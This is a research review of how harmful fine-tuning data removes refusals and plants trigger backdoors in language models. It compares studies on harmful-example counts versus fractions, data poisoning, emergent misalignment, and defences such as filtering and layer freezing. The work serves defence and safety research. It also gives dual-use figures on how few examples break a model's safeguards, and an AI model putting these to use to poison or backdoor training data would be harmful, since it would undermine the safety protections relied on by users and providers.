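*GradShield*'s main sweep keeps the dataset at 1,000 examples and replaces dialogue summaries with explicitly harmful question-and-answer pairs. The team trained Llama 3.1 8B on each resulting dataset for three epochs. The table shows attack success rates without a defence and after one or two rounds of filtering.

| Harmful fraction | Harmful examples | Undefended | One round | Two rounds |
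|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 95% | 1% | not needed |
| 30% | 300 | 98% | 2% | not needed |
| 50% | 500 | 98% | 26% | 1% |
| 70% | 700 | 99% | 45% | 0% |
| 90% | 900 | 97% | 95% | 25% |

The undefended curve is flat from its first point, at 100 harmful examples. The only lower figure is the 4% from before fine-tuning, so the whole rise happens between 0 and 100 harmful examples, where the sweep has no measurements.

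GradShield scores each example by how much training on it would weaken refusals. It measures safety with S, the model's preference for beginning its answer to a harmful prompt with "I" (as in "I can't help") over "Sure". One step of plain gradient descent on an example changes the weights by −η∇L, where L is the loss on that example and η is the learning rate. This changes S by about −η(∇L · ∇S), so a large positive value of ∇L · ∇S means the example would push the model away from refusing. The system removes the highest-scoring examples, trains again from the original model and tests the result. It repeats the filtering if the model fails.

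One round was enough when 10% or 30% of the examples were harmful. At 90% it achieved almost nothing, perhaps because the system chooses its cut-off from the distribution of scores in the file, and most of that file was harmful. Missing a small share of the harmful examples also matters more at 90%, since a filter that caught 95% of 900 harmful examples would still leave 45.

*Learning to Stay Safe* tests harmful fractions from 1% to 100%, using Alpaca as the clean data in the mixed runs. Its main results use 300 harmful examples and no clean ones. After 20 epochs of ordinary fine-tuning on these examples, five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters had attack success rates of 96% to 97%, compared with between 0.3% and 8.7% before. With the paper's defence, the rates after fine-tuning were between 1.7% and 9.1%.

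The defence, called adaptive regularisation, adjusts the training objective according to how risky each batch looks:

loss = (1 − β) × loss on the customer's examples + β × divergence from the original model.

A classifier or judge model gives the batch a risk score r from 0 to 1, and β is set to 0.1 + 0.8r. A batch that looks safe gives β = 0.1, so the model mostly learns the customer's task. A batch that looks dangerous gives β = 0.9, which keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

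When every example is harmful, every batch should get a high risk score. When only 1% are harmful, at the paper's batch size of 8, a harmful example usually shares its batch with seven clean ones. If the score were an average over the batch, one clearly harmful example would raise β only to about 0.2. The all-harmful results therefore don't establish how well the defence works on diluted data, even though diluted data contains fewer harmful examples.

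*Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* doesn't vary the harmful fraction. It describes the threat as a small harmful share in a benign file, but its test file contains 500 harmful examples and no benign ones. The defence changes the provider's safety training before any customer data arrives. It combines two existing methods, one that trains the model to stay safe when its internal representations shift and one that makes simulated harmful updates less effective.

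Before the harmful fine-tuning, all the models refused all ten test prompts. Afterwards, the model trained with the combined method refused 20%, the one with only the first component 30%, and the one with only the second 50%. The combined method had the best (lowest) moderation score, 0.315, against 0.411 and 0.401 for the components. The comparison has no undefended run, and each of these results comes from a single run. A repeat of the combined method gave a refusal rate of 40%. With ten prompts, even the gap between 20% and 50% could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.35 on Fisher's exact test).

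### Flat and uneven curves

The defended runs on SST-2 suggest that a flat curve means the model has almost no safety left to lose, not that extra harmful examples have no effect. As harmful data increases from 5% to 50%, Peng and colleagues' undefended score rises by only 9 points, but SafeInstr's rises by 35 and CWAC's by 20, so the additional examples do have an effect when the model starts from a safer position.

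The highest rate of harmful answers a model can reach may be well below 100%. In *Learning to Stay Safe*, the undefended models trained only on harmful data gave harmful answers to 85% of prompts from HarmBench, a public safety test, but to 41% of BeaverTails prompts. A curve that levels off at 41% on BeaverTails could therefore come from a model that hardly ever refuses.

The kind of harmful data also affects how quickly a curve levels off. Hu and colleagues combined 1,000 summaries with 100 harmful examples from either of two collections, a harmful fraction of 9.1%. The attack success rate was 98% when the examples were direct answers to harmful questions, but 16% when they were milder conversations from an Anthropic red-teaming collection (a record of people trying to provoke bad behaviour). A sweep with the second collection might have shown a gradual rise over the range in which the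 first collection's curve was flat.

Chance variation probably accounts for much of the unevenness. When Peng and colleagues mixed harmful data into GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama-3-8B without a defence had harmful scores of 68.75, 58.60, 78.90 and 82.50 at 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% harmful data. The paper reports its clean runs twice, with no stated difference in settings. Llama-3-8B scores 65.47 on the news task in one table and 44.25 in another, and Gemma-2-9B scores 32.51 and 52.12 on SST-2. If repeat runs can differ by 20 points, the 10-point drop between 5% and 10% harmful data needs no other explanation. CWAC's scores in the GSM8K sweep rise smoothly, from 7.8 to 10.0.

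These mathematics runs are also an exception to the rule about task accuracy. Without a defence, accuracy was between 57.5% and 63.7% when the file contained harmful data, compared with 71% to 76% in the two clean runs. The drop would still be a poor way to detect harmful data, because accuracy was lowest at the smallest harmful fraction, and a provider that trained the model only once would have no clean run for comparison.

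### Why a sweep from 10% says little about dilution

At 10% harmful data, a model rarely goes long without training on a harmful example. With the batch size of 8 in *GradShield*, about 57% of updates include at least one, compared with 2% for Bowen and colleagues' files with 0.5% harmful data. If clean data protects a model by undoing damage between harmful examples, it has little opportunity to do so in a sweep that starts at 10%.

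Like Bowen and colleagues' runs, this sweep keeps the dataset size fixed, so its results cannot separate the effect of the number of harmful examples, k, from the effect of their fraction, f. Two invented formulas for the attack success rate illustrate the problem. The first, 1 − e^(−k/30), depends only on the number, and the second, 1 − e^(−f/0.03), depends only on the fraction. In a file of 1,000 examples, the formulas give the same curve, with a rate of 96% for 100 harmful examples and almost 100% for 300 or more, which is close to the curve Hu and colleagues measured. For 100 harmful examples in a file of 50,000, the first formula still gives 96%, but the second gives about 6%.

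Even if the number of harmful examples were known to be what matters, the sweep would not show how many are needed for an attack to succeed. Changing the 30 in the first formula to 10 would change the predicted attack success rate by only a few percentage points at harmful fractions of 10% and above, but it would reduce the number of harmful examples needed for a 50% success rate from about 21 to 7.

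## A fixed number of harmful examples in growing amounts of clean data

Souly and colleagues, a team mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo with growing amounts of clean data. They were teaching the models a backdoor, so their finding that the number of harmful examples matters far more than their share of the data applies most directly to harmful behaviour that needs a trigger.

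### Three kinds of training data

The aim of the Llama runs was a model that complies with harmful questions when a trigger phrase follows them and refuses them otherwise. The training files contain three kinds of example:

- Harmful examples pair a harmful question and the trigger with an answer that complies.
- Safety examples pair a harmful question, without the trigger, with a refusal.
- Ordinary examples pair a harmless instruction with a normal answer.

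The number of safety examples always equals the number of harmful ones, k, so a file of N examples has N − 2k ordinary ones. With 50 of each, a file of 1,000 has 900 ordinary examples and a file of 100,000 has 99,900. The safety examples are there to tie the harmful behaviour to the trigger. Without them, the model might learn to comply with harmful questions in general, and anyone who tested it would notice.

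Souly and colleagues trained for one epoch, so the model saw each of the k harmful examples once. They used a constant learning rate of 0.00005 and a batch size of 32, so a file of 1,000 examples takes 32 updates and a file of 100,000 takes 3,125. If 20 harmful examples are scattered at random, about 15 of the 32 updates in the small run will include at least one, compared with about 20 of the 3,125 updates in the large run, or less than 1%.

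The researchers kept only questions that the original Llama refused, so any compliance after training reflects a change in the model. GPT-4o classified each answer as complying or refusing. They ran each combination of k and N five times and highlighted the median.

### Success at three dataset sizes

On Llama, the attack success rate rose with the number of harmful examples in nearly the same way whether the file held 1,000 or 100,000 examples. In one run with 100 harmful examples out of 1,000, the model complied with 96% of harmful questions that included the trigger. It refused all harmful questions without a trigger and 93% of those with a similar but wrong trigger.

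GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the same pattern in this test, but it took more harmful examples to reach a high success rate. Souly and colleagues could not tell why, because OpenAI does not publish how its service trains the model. The service may use LoRA or a lower learning rate, for instance.

The team also taught GPT-3.5 Turbo a harmless backdoor in which it answered in German when the trigger appeared. The clean examples were general-knowledge questions with English answers. Because these all show the normal behaviour, the test has no separate safety examples. The batch size is 1, so k German examples always produce k updates on German text, however much clean data surrounds them. This makes the comparison better controlled than in the Llama runs, where harmful examples share batches with each other more often in a small dataset than in a large one.

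At dataset sizes of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000, the success rate passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 German examples. Those counts are 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest. If the success rate depended on the fraction, a model that needed 50 examples in the smallest dataset would need 5,000 in the largest.

The range is wide enough to hide a modest effect of dataset size. The smallest file could need 50 harmful examples and the largest 90, and both numbers would still fall within the range. The runs on 100,000 examples were also expensive, so the researchers tested most counts only once at that size. The experiment rules out a nearly proportional effect of clean data, but it cannot show that the effect is zero.

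Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in pretraining. In their experiments, 250 documents taught models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters to produce gibberish after a trigger, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest's. 100 documents were too few for any of the models.

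The number of harmful examples needed varies greatly between behaviours. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) varied the harmful and clean counts separately over 161 fine-tuning runs on a tool-using model, and also found that success tracked the number of harmful examples. But no run with fewer than 750 harmful examples succeeded, even when they made up nearly half the file.

### Learning rate

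The learning rate had a clearer effect than the amount of clean data. In the German test with 1,000 examples, the number needed to pass 80% fell from 90 to 20 as the learning-rate multiplier, a setting in OpenAI's service, rose from 1 to 16. The Llama runs with 10,000 examples also tended to need more harmful examples at lower learning rates.

The number of harmful examples required is not inversely proportional to the learning rate. If it were, raising the rate sixteenfold would have cut the requirement from 90 examples to about six. Any threshold such as "50 examples" therefore applies only to a particular training recipe, and a provider that uses a different learning rate would have to measure its own.

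Lowering the learning rate steadily to zero, as Bowen and colleagues did, made little difference to the Llama results as long as the harmful examples were spread randomly through the file.

### The order of the examples

Souly and colleagues also tried putting all the harmful and safety examples at the beginning or the end of the Llama training run. Random order was the most effective overall. Putting the harmful examples at the end worked about as well when there were at least 100, but 20 were not enough. When the learning rate fell during training, putting them at the end hardly worked, because each update was very small by then.

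When the harmful examples came at the end, the amount of clean data did matter, and the model needed fewer harmful examples after a short run of ordinary training than after a long one. The researchers have no good explanation, but they suspect that ordinary training moves the weights to a point from which the harmful behaviour is harder to learn. So the finding that the number of harmful examples matters far more than their fraction holds for shuffled data, but may not hold when the harmful examples come in one block.

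Harmful examples at the beginning were mostly ineffective because the clean training that followed gradually removed the backdoor. After 100,000 clean examples, the success rate was close to zero however many harmful examples the model had seen. (The paper equates this with 32,000 steps, but at a batch size of 32 it is about 3,100.) Oddly, a backdoor learned from 20 harmful examples at the beginning partly survived a shorter period of clean training, even though 20 at the end had not produced one.

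A provider could add clean training after every customer's job, but 100,000 examples would be a hundred times the size of a 1,000-example upload. Far fewer examples seem to be needed if they directly oppose the unwanted behaviour. The team took GPT-3.5 models that had learned the German backdoor from 90 or 180 examples and trained them further on German questions with English answers. About 100 of these examples brought the backdoor's success rate below 30%, though not to zero. The comparison with Llama is loose because both the model and the behaviour differ. The correction also depended on knowing that the problem was an unwanted switch to German.

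### The fitted formulas

Souly and colleagues summarised their results with formulas that they found by symbolic regression, a computer search through combinations of simple mathematical operations for one that fits the data. For the Llama runs, the search produced

success = 0.86 × N^(−0.86^k).

With no harmful examples, 0.86^k is 1, so the predicted success rate is 0.86 ÷ N, or practically zero. Each additional harmful example shrinks the exponent by 14%. As the exponent approaches zero, N raised to that power approaches 1 and the success rate approaches 86%.

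To find how many harmful examples give a success rate s, divide both sides by 0.86 and take logarithms twice:

k = ln[ln N ÷ ln(0.86 ÷ s)] ÷ ln(1 ÷ 0.86).

For 50% success, ln(0.86 ÷ 0.5) is 0.542. At N = 1,000, ln N is 6.91, so k = ln(6.91 ÷ 0.542) ÷ 0.151, or about 17. At N = 100,000, ln N is 11.51 and k is about 20. By this formula, a dataset 100 times larger needs only three more harmful examples for the same success rate. The harmful fraction falls from 1.7% to 0.02%, or from one example in every 59 to one in every 5,000.

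The count grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset size. Squaring the dataset size doubles ln N, which adds ln 2 ÷ 0.151, or between four and five, to the count. Growing the dataset from a thousand examples to a million would raise the number of harmful examples needed for 50% success from about 17 to between 21 and 22, if the formula held that far.

The formula does give clean data some protective effect, mainly when there are few harmful examples:

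| Harmful examples | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 | N = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 11% | 7% |
| 20 | 61% | 55% | 49% |
| 30 | 80% | 78% | 76% |
| 50 | 86% | 86% | 85% |

A hundred times more data cuts the predicted success rate by almost two thirds when there are ten harmful examples, but makes practically no difference when there are 50. Researchers who tested only high counts would therefore conclude that clean data has no effect.

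These predictions are rough. The formula cannot give a success rate above 86%, but the run with 100 harmful examples out of 1,000 reached 96%. The researchers report an average error of 0.007, so some individual runs must have larger errors.

For the German test, the formula is

success = (2 ÷ N)^(0.9^k).

This formula predicts 80% success with about 32 German examples at N = 1,000 and about 37 at N = 100,000, both well below the 50 to 90 that the team observed. Rounding may explain the gap. The constant given as 0.9 could be anything from 0.85 to 0.95, and over that range the prediction for N = 1,000 runs from about 20 to 65 examples. A value of 0.94 would give just over 50. Rounding affects the Llama formula less because its constants have two decimal places. Changing the 0.86 in its exponent to 0.855 or 0.865 changes its result of 17 by less than one.

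Both formulas are best read as descriptions of the runs that produced them. Souly and colleagues warn that adding or removing a few data points, or allowing the search different operations, could produce a different equation. They also looked for the simplest formula that included both k and N, so the presence of N is not independent evidence that dataset size matters. The German test used only three dataset sizes, so many other functions of N would fit about as well.

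### Why clean batches may leave the behaviour in place

It might seem that thousands of clean updates ought to cancel 20 harmful ones. Whether they do depends on how much a clean example affects the model's answer to a harmful prompt. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses a formula from earlier work by Ren and Sutherland for the effect of a single training step. If the model trains on prompt x with response y, the change in its log-probabilities for a different prompt x′ is approximately

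−η × A(x′) × K(x′, x) × G(x, y).

Here η is the learning rate and G is the error signal from the training example. A converts changes in the model's raw scores into changes in log-probability. K measures how much the outputs for the two prompts depend on the same weights in the same way. If K is close to zero, the model's answer to x′ barely changes no matter how many times it trains on x.

The extreme case is a model with two weights whose output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₂ is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if not. Under squared error, each training example changes w₂ by an amount proportional to the error times x₂. Clean examples have x₂ = 0, so they never change w₂. A harmful example has x₂ = 1, so it does change w₂, and no amount of clean data will undo the change.

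*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that if the clean data does not vary at all in the direction a harmful example uses, a linear model trained with that example behaves the same on clean inputs as one trained without it. The paper also cites earlier work that found nearly perpendicular gradients for backdoor and normal tasks, which would make K small.

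A language model uses many of the same weights for different tasks, so the separation cannot be complete. In the Llama runs, training on 100,000 clean examples after the harmful ones removed the backdoor, which confirms this. It is therefore surprising that the same amount of clean data has so little effect when it is mixed with the harmful examples.

As a rough calculation, suppose that every harmful example strengthens the backdoor by the same amount and that clean training weakens it at a constant rate. The Llama formula gives 50% success for 17 harmful examples in a small file. To bring a backdoor learned from 100 harmful examples below that level, 100,000 clean examples would have to remove at least 83% of its strength. If the harmful examples were instead spread evenly through the same clean data, about 47% of their combined effect would remain at the end. The model would then need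 about 36 harmful examples for 50% success, but the formula gives 20.

One possible reason is that grouping the harmful examples in a block produces a weaker backdoor from the start. A block of a hundred harmful and a hundred safety examples fills about six batches of 32, whereas shuffling them into a large file spreads the harmful ones over nearly a hundred updates. In separate pretraining runs, Souly and colleagues found that models needed more harmful samples when each batch contained many of them. They suggest that a model needs a certain number of training steps on harmful data, but they did not test this directly.

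However, clean data can protect a model in some settings, and *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found that it can even strengthen certain hidden behaviours.

### Harmful requests without the trigger

The Llama models still refused nearly all harmful questions that lacked the trigger. Safety did not decline generally in these runs, so we cannot tell from them whether such a decline would depend on the number of harmful examples or their fraction of the data.

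The safety examples are one reason to expect a difference. Each additional harmful example came with an additional refusal, so the training that preserved ordinary safety grew along with the training that created the backdoor. A log of customer conversations with a few bad answers would not normally include a matching set of refusals. In Qi and colleagues' runs without a trigger, an equal number of safety examples prevented most of the damage.

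Clean data may also affect responses to plain harmful requests more than responses to triggered ones. Ordinary examples don't contain the trigger, but many are questions or instructions, like most harmful requests. Training on them could make a model refuse more or less often. Peng and colleagues' model became much less safe after training on film reviews alone. Souly and colleagues saw something closer to the reverse on a test of 100 harmless questions that sound dangerous. The original Llama refused 6% of them, and a version trained on 1,000 examples with no harmful ones refused 29%. A version with 100 harmful examples in its training file refused 39%, but with so few test questions, the difference between 29% and 39% could be chance. Their ordinary data seems to have made the model more cautious, so it would be a poor guide to the effect of clean data that weakens refusals.

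Research on damage that needs no trigger has tended to relate it to the fraction of the data that is corrupted. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the pretraining data and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. Its relative loss in performance was roughly C × f^a, where f is the corrupted fraction and C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. But they compared models trained for the same length of time, so the number of corrupted examples rose with the fraction, and the formula does not establish that the fraction rather than the number causes the damage. They also measured general language ability, which is different from willingness to refuse.

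Anthropic, in its own account of the pretraining runs, says it is unclear whether the pattern will hold for more complex behaviours such as bypassing safety guardrails. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) gives some reason for that caution. A tool-use backdoor planted at the lowest rates appeared on at most 1.4% of triggered prompts after later training, although each of those results comes from a single run.

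A direct test of general safety would repeat the experiment with harmful examples that have no trigger, leave out the matching refusals, and compare each run with its clean control.

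## Five, fifteen and thirty-five harmful examples in a job of one hundred

In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mixed files of 100 examples, of which 5, 15 or 35 were harmful. The harmful examples had no trigger and no matching refusals. The paper mainly tests a defence called layer freezing, but its undefended runs also show how little harmful data it takes to damage a model in a small customer job.

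The harmful examples came from PKU-SafeRLHF, which Bowen and colleagues also used, and the clean ones from Alpaca. The team trained rank-16 LoRA adapters for three epochs at a batch size of 4, which takes 75 updates. Five harmful examples are therefore used 15 times in total, across about 14 of the 75 updates. The learning rate was 0.0002, four times the starting rate in Bowen and colleagues' runs.

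### Refusals and task performance

An answer counts as a refusal if its first 400 characters contain a stock refusal phrase and the original model assigns the text a reasonably high probability, which rules out gibberish. Llama Guard, a moderation model from Meta, separately classifies each answer as safe or unsafe. Over-refusal is the share of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts that the model refuses. Task loss is the average −log p over correct responses that were not in the training file, so lower is better.

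| Training file | Refusals | Unsafe answers | Over-refusal | Task loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before fine-tuning) | 92–96% | 4–5% | 6% | 1.942 |
| 5 harmful, 95 clean | 0–10% | 78–94% | 0% | 1.441–1.532 |
| 15 harmful, 85 clean | 0–2% | 82–98% | 0% | 1.457–1.494 |
| 35 harmful, 65 clean | 0–2% | 98–100% | 0% | 1.436–1.452 |

The ranges cover three runs with different random seeds. The seed determines the adapter's starting weights, the batch order and which harmful examples go into the file.

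Five harmful examples removed nearly all the refusals, so adding 10 or 30 more could reduce them only slightly further. The model still learned the customer's task. If the loss is an average per token in natural logs, as is usual, the model's typical probability for each correct token rose from about 14% to between 22% and 24%. The model also stopped refusing harmless prompts that sound dangerous, so a customer who tested it on ordinary work might well think it had improved.

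*Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) points out that phrase matching can undercount refusals after fine-tuning because training changes the model's style. Undercounting can't explain much of the drop in refusals here, since Llama Guard rated at least 78% of the answers unsafe.

### How much the clean examples contributed

The table has no clean control, because Lee and colleagues do not report how often the model refuses after training on 100 clean examples. They come closest in a test that moves internal states from one model to another. They fine-tuned a copy of Llama on benign data alone, with the same adapter rank and training schedule as the harmful runs. They then ran it alongside the original and replaced the output of the original's last layer with the copy's. After the last layer, the model only converts its internal state into words, and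 the adapter doesn't change that step, so the result should be close to what the benign copy would have written by itself.

The patched model refused 70–80% of 40 harmful prompts, compared with 93–95% for the original. This suggests that benign training accounts for roughly 15 to 25 points of the drop in the refusal rate, and the five harmful examples account for most of the rest.

Some of the same researchers report a far larger effect from benign data in *Skin-Deep* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026). They fine-tuned seven models on only harmless Alpaca examples. After five examples, Llama-3.1-8B complied with all 50 harmful test prompts, while four of the other models complied with 4% or fewer. After ten, all seven complied with at least 94%.

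However, the two papers tested Llama under quite different conditions. In *Skin-Deep*, Llama complied with 30% of the harmful prompts before any fine-tuning, and in a separate test it refused only 14% of AdvBench prompts. In the other paper, it refused 92–96% of prompts from the same list. The 70–80% figure comes from a more comparable setup and is the better guide to the effect of the clean examples, but it is only an indirect measurement. A run on 100 clean Alpaca examples, scored in the same way as the mixed runs, would measure that effect directly.

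### Layer freezing

Llama-3.1-8B processes text through 32 layers, each working on the output of the one before. Freezing a layer means leaving its weights unchanged during fine-tuning while the other layers are updated. A provider can do this without knowing which examples are harmful, or whether any are.

Li, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, proposed freezing the layers that seem to matter most for recognising harmful requests. To find them, they measured how far apart a model's internal states were for two harmless prompts, and for a harmless prompt and a harmful one. Both pairs were about equally far apart in the early layers, but in the middle layers the harmless and harmful prompts began to separate more than the two harmless ones did. The researchers saw no such gap in the models before safety training, so they concluded that safety training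 had created it. They then narrowed the range of layers by strengthening different groups of them and counting how often the model refused harmless questions.

Lee and colleagues used a different test to choose which layers to freeze. They replaced a damaged model's internal state at one layer with the original model's and checked whether refusals returned. On Llama, refusals returned when they did this at about layer 17 or later, counting from 0. The later layers could evidently still produce a refusal when given an undamaged state. They therefore froze layers 0 to 17, the first 18 of the 32. As a control, they froze the last 18 instead.

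| Harmful examples in 100 | Refusals, no freezing | Refusals, last 18 layers frozen | Refusals, first 18 layers frozen | Unsafe answers, first 18 layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0–10% | 2–6% | 74–92% | 8–16% |
| 15 | 0–2% | 0–2% | 8–14% | 42–66% |
| 35 | 0–2% | 0–2% | 0–4% | 64–86% |

With five harmful examples, freezing the first 18 layers preserved most of the refusals, while freezing the last 18 preserved almost none, so the benefit depends on which layers are frozen, not just how many. With the first 18 frozen, the refusal rate was 74–92%, about what benign training alone seems to leave, which suggests that freezing them blocked nearly all of the damage from the harmful examples. The task loss was between 1.524 and 1.562, slightly worse than without freezing but much better than before training.

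With 15 harmful examples, refusals fell to 8–14%, but the defence still had some effect, since 42–66% of answers were unsafe with freezing and 82–98% without it. Some answers count as neither refusals nor unsafe because they don't use a stock refusal phrase and don't help with the request. When the team trained models on 100 harmful examples alone, 30% of answers were of this kind with freezing, compared with 7% without it. Many restated the request and then said it was illegal or unethical.

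### Purely harmful files on six models

The same team also trained six models on 5, 10, 25, 50 or 100 harmful examples with no clean data. They counted a run as successful if the model then refused at most 20% of harmful prompts. The table gives the number of successful runs out of three.

| Model | 5 harmful | 10 harmful | 25, 50 or 100 harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 3 | 3 each |
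| Yi-1.5-9B | 3 | 3 | 3 each |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1 | 3 | 3 each |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0 | 2 | 3 each |
| Tulu-3-8B-DPO | 0 | 0 | 3 each |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0 | 0 | 3 each |

Five examples were enough for Llama and Yi, but Tulu and OLMo-2-7B needed more than ten. Model size doesn't explain the order. Tulu and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started from the same pretrained weights, so the difference between them must come from what their developers did afterwards. A model with a zero in the table may still have been harmed, because a drop from refusing 99% of harmful prompts to refusing 25% would still count as an unsuccessful run.

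The results for OLMo-2-13B appear to conflict with another part of the paper. When Lee and colleagues compared runs with and without freezing, no undefended run on this model succeeded with 5 or 10 harmful examples, yet the table above shows one success at 5 and three at 10. The two sets of results come from separately trained models, so both can be correct. Even if the underlying success rate were the same in both sets, a split of three successes to none at 10 examples would occur by chance about one time in ten. OLMo-2-13B is probably close to its breaking point at these counts, so the choice of examples and other random details can decide the outcome.

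The freezing results also varied between models. With 25 harmful examples and the early layers frozen, OLMo-2-7B refused 95–98% of harmful prompts, but Tulu refused only 21–52% and Qwen 33–60%. With ten examples, freezing Yi's early layers kept refusals at 85–93%, but freezing the same number of late layers worked nearly as well, so the choice of layers may not have mattered. When Llama was trained on harmful examples alone, freezing preserved its refusals with ten examples but failed with 25, which fits the failure with 15 in the mixed file.

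In the Llama runs, five harmful examples alone left the undefended model's refusals at 0–5%, and adding 95 clean ones left them at 0–10%. Reducing the harmful fraction from 100% to 5% therefore gave that model almost no protection. With the first 18 layers frozen, refusals were 91–96% without the clean examples and 74–92% with them, so if anything the clean examples lowered refusals.

In another set of nine runs, the team mixed 100 harmful examples with 50 to 800 Alpaca instructions answered in the style of letters. The harmful fraction ranged from 67% to 11%, and refusals stayed at 0–1%. But 100 examples is twenty times the number needed for Llama, so the runs could have missed even a sizeable protective effect. Training on the letter-style answers alone also lowered refusals.

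Souly and colleagues found the count result for backdoors. These comparisons extend it to general refusals, but only in small files. They don't show whether five harmful examples would still make Llama stop refusing harmful requests if mixed with 5,000 clean ones.

### Accidental and chosen contamination

Lee and colleagues regard the mixed file as the realistic case for a provider, since a provider could discard a model trained only on harmful data. They conclude that freezing can protect a customer whose data is a few percent harmful by accident. It doesn't protect against someone who chooses the harmful fraction, because they can pick one outside the range where freezing works.

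The second half of this conclusion is sound, but the first half depends on the size of the file. If 5% of the examples are harmful by accident, a 100-example file contains five harmful examples, but a log of 1,000 conversations contains 50, well above the 15 at which freezing had already failed on Llama.

Li and colleagues did test freezing on about that many harmful examples. They added 50, 100 or 200 harmful examples to 1,000 clean ones and measured the share of AdvBench prompts that each model answered. Lee and colleagues overlook these runs when they describe the earlier work as using only backdoor or ordinary data.

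| Harmful examples added | Llama-2-7b-chat, no freezing | Llama-2-7b-chat, frozen | Phi-3-mini, no freezing | Phi-3-mini, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 26.0% | 7.9% | 59.4% | 8.1% |
| 100 | 53.7% | 25.6% | 90.7% | 23.3% |
| 200 | 93.5% | 68.3% | 98.8% | 78.8% |

Here freezing worked fairly well with 50 harmful examples but lost much of its effect by 200. Fifty examples damaged the undefended Llama-2 model far less than five damaged Llama-3.1 in the newer experiment. The models, training settings and amounts of clean data all differ, so we can't tell which of these made the harmful examples less effective. Much of the damage to Phi-3-mini may not come from the harmful examples, since the model answered 40% of the prompts after ordinary fine-tuning on clean data in a separate run.

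Each accidental example may also do less damage. PKU-SafeRLHF pairs are openly harmful, whereas an assistant's mistakes in a customer's log are likely to be milder, and Hu and colleagues found that milder conversations weakened refusals much less. Lee and colleagues varied only the number of harmful examples, not the kind, and did not collect real accidental ones. Their runs can therefore show how the effect of freezing changes as harmful examples increase, but not whether it depends on the examples being accidental or deliberate.

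### Why five percent is not one dose

At 5% harmful, a file of 100 examples contains five harmful examples and a file of 5,000 contains 250. With three epochs at a batch size of 4, both files average 0.2 harmful examples per update, but training takes 75 updates on the smaller file and 3,750 on the larger. Bowen and colleagues' lowest fraction, 0.5%, is a tenth of 5% but amounts to 25 harmful examples, five times as many as in the file of 100.

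Suppose a provider accepts any file in which no more than 1% of the examples are harmful.

| Examples in the file | Harmful examples allowed at 1% | Five harmful examples as a share of the file |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 10% |
| 100 | 1 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.5% |
| 5,000 | 50 | 0.1% |
| 50,000 | 500 | 0.01% |

The 1% limit allows no harmful examples in a file of 50, the size OpenAI's guide suggests starting with. It allows 50 in a file of 5,000, ten times the number that damaged Llama in the file of 100. If damage depends mainly on the count, a percentage limit is strictest for the smallest files and becomes looser as files grow. To exclude five harmful examples from a file of 5,000, the limit would have to be below 0.1%.

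A limit on the number of harmful examples would avoid this problem, but it would have to be set separately for each model and training recipe. Llama stopped refusing harmful prompts after training on five harmful examples, while Tulu, built on the same pretrained weights, still refused more than 20% of them after ten. These runs also don't establish a safe number for Llama, because the team tested nothing between zero and five.

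## Settings in which clean data protects the model

Diluting harmful data with clean data works much better against some kinds of damage than against the loss of refusals in Llama, where mixing 95 clean examples with five harmful ones did almost nothing. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on bad answers in one narrow area starts to misbehave generally, and fairly small amounts of clean data can prevent most of this general misbehavior. Dilution also helps in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where models did not learn one kind of backdoor unless it made up about 5% of the data.

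### Wrong answers mixed with correct ones

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 ordinary coding requests, each answered with code that had a security hole the user hadn't asked for. The model then praised Nazis, lied and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Unlike in the harmful examples discussed so far, the request in these training pairs is harmless and only the answer is bad. We call such pairs wrong examples, and their share of the file the wrong fraction.

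In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) measured how much correct data it takes to prevent emergent misalignment. They kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and varied the mix of secure and insecure code, or of correct and subtly wrong health advice. They then tested the fine-tuned GPT-4o on 44 prompts that might bring out bad behaviour, such as a request for ways to make money quickly. A grader counted answers that showed an intent to harm or control people, or that promoted illegal or unethical acts.

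Misbehaviour appeared when 25% of the health advice examples, or 1,500, were wrong. For code it took 75%, or 4,500 examples, and even then the effect was mild. At 5%, or 300 wrong examples, the misbehaviour score was zero in both domains, although five harmful examples in the 100-example file had removed nearly all of Llama's refusals. Wang and colleagues warn against treating 25% as a safe limit, since other studies have changed models' behaviour with much smaller fractions.

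The model's internal state changed at a lower share of wrong data than its answers did. The team examined it with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's internal state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature, which they call the toxic persona, responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o's internal state made the model misbehave, and subtracting it from misaligned models made them behave better. In the mixed runs, this feature was already substantially more active at 5% wrong data. This doesn't prove that the model would misbehave in some situation the test missed, but it does show that a model can score zero on the test even though its internal state has changed.

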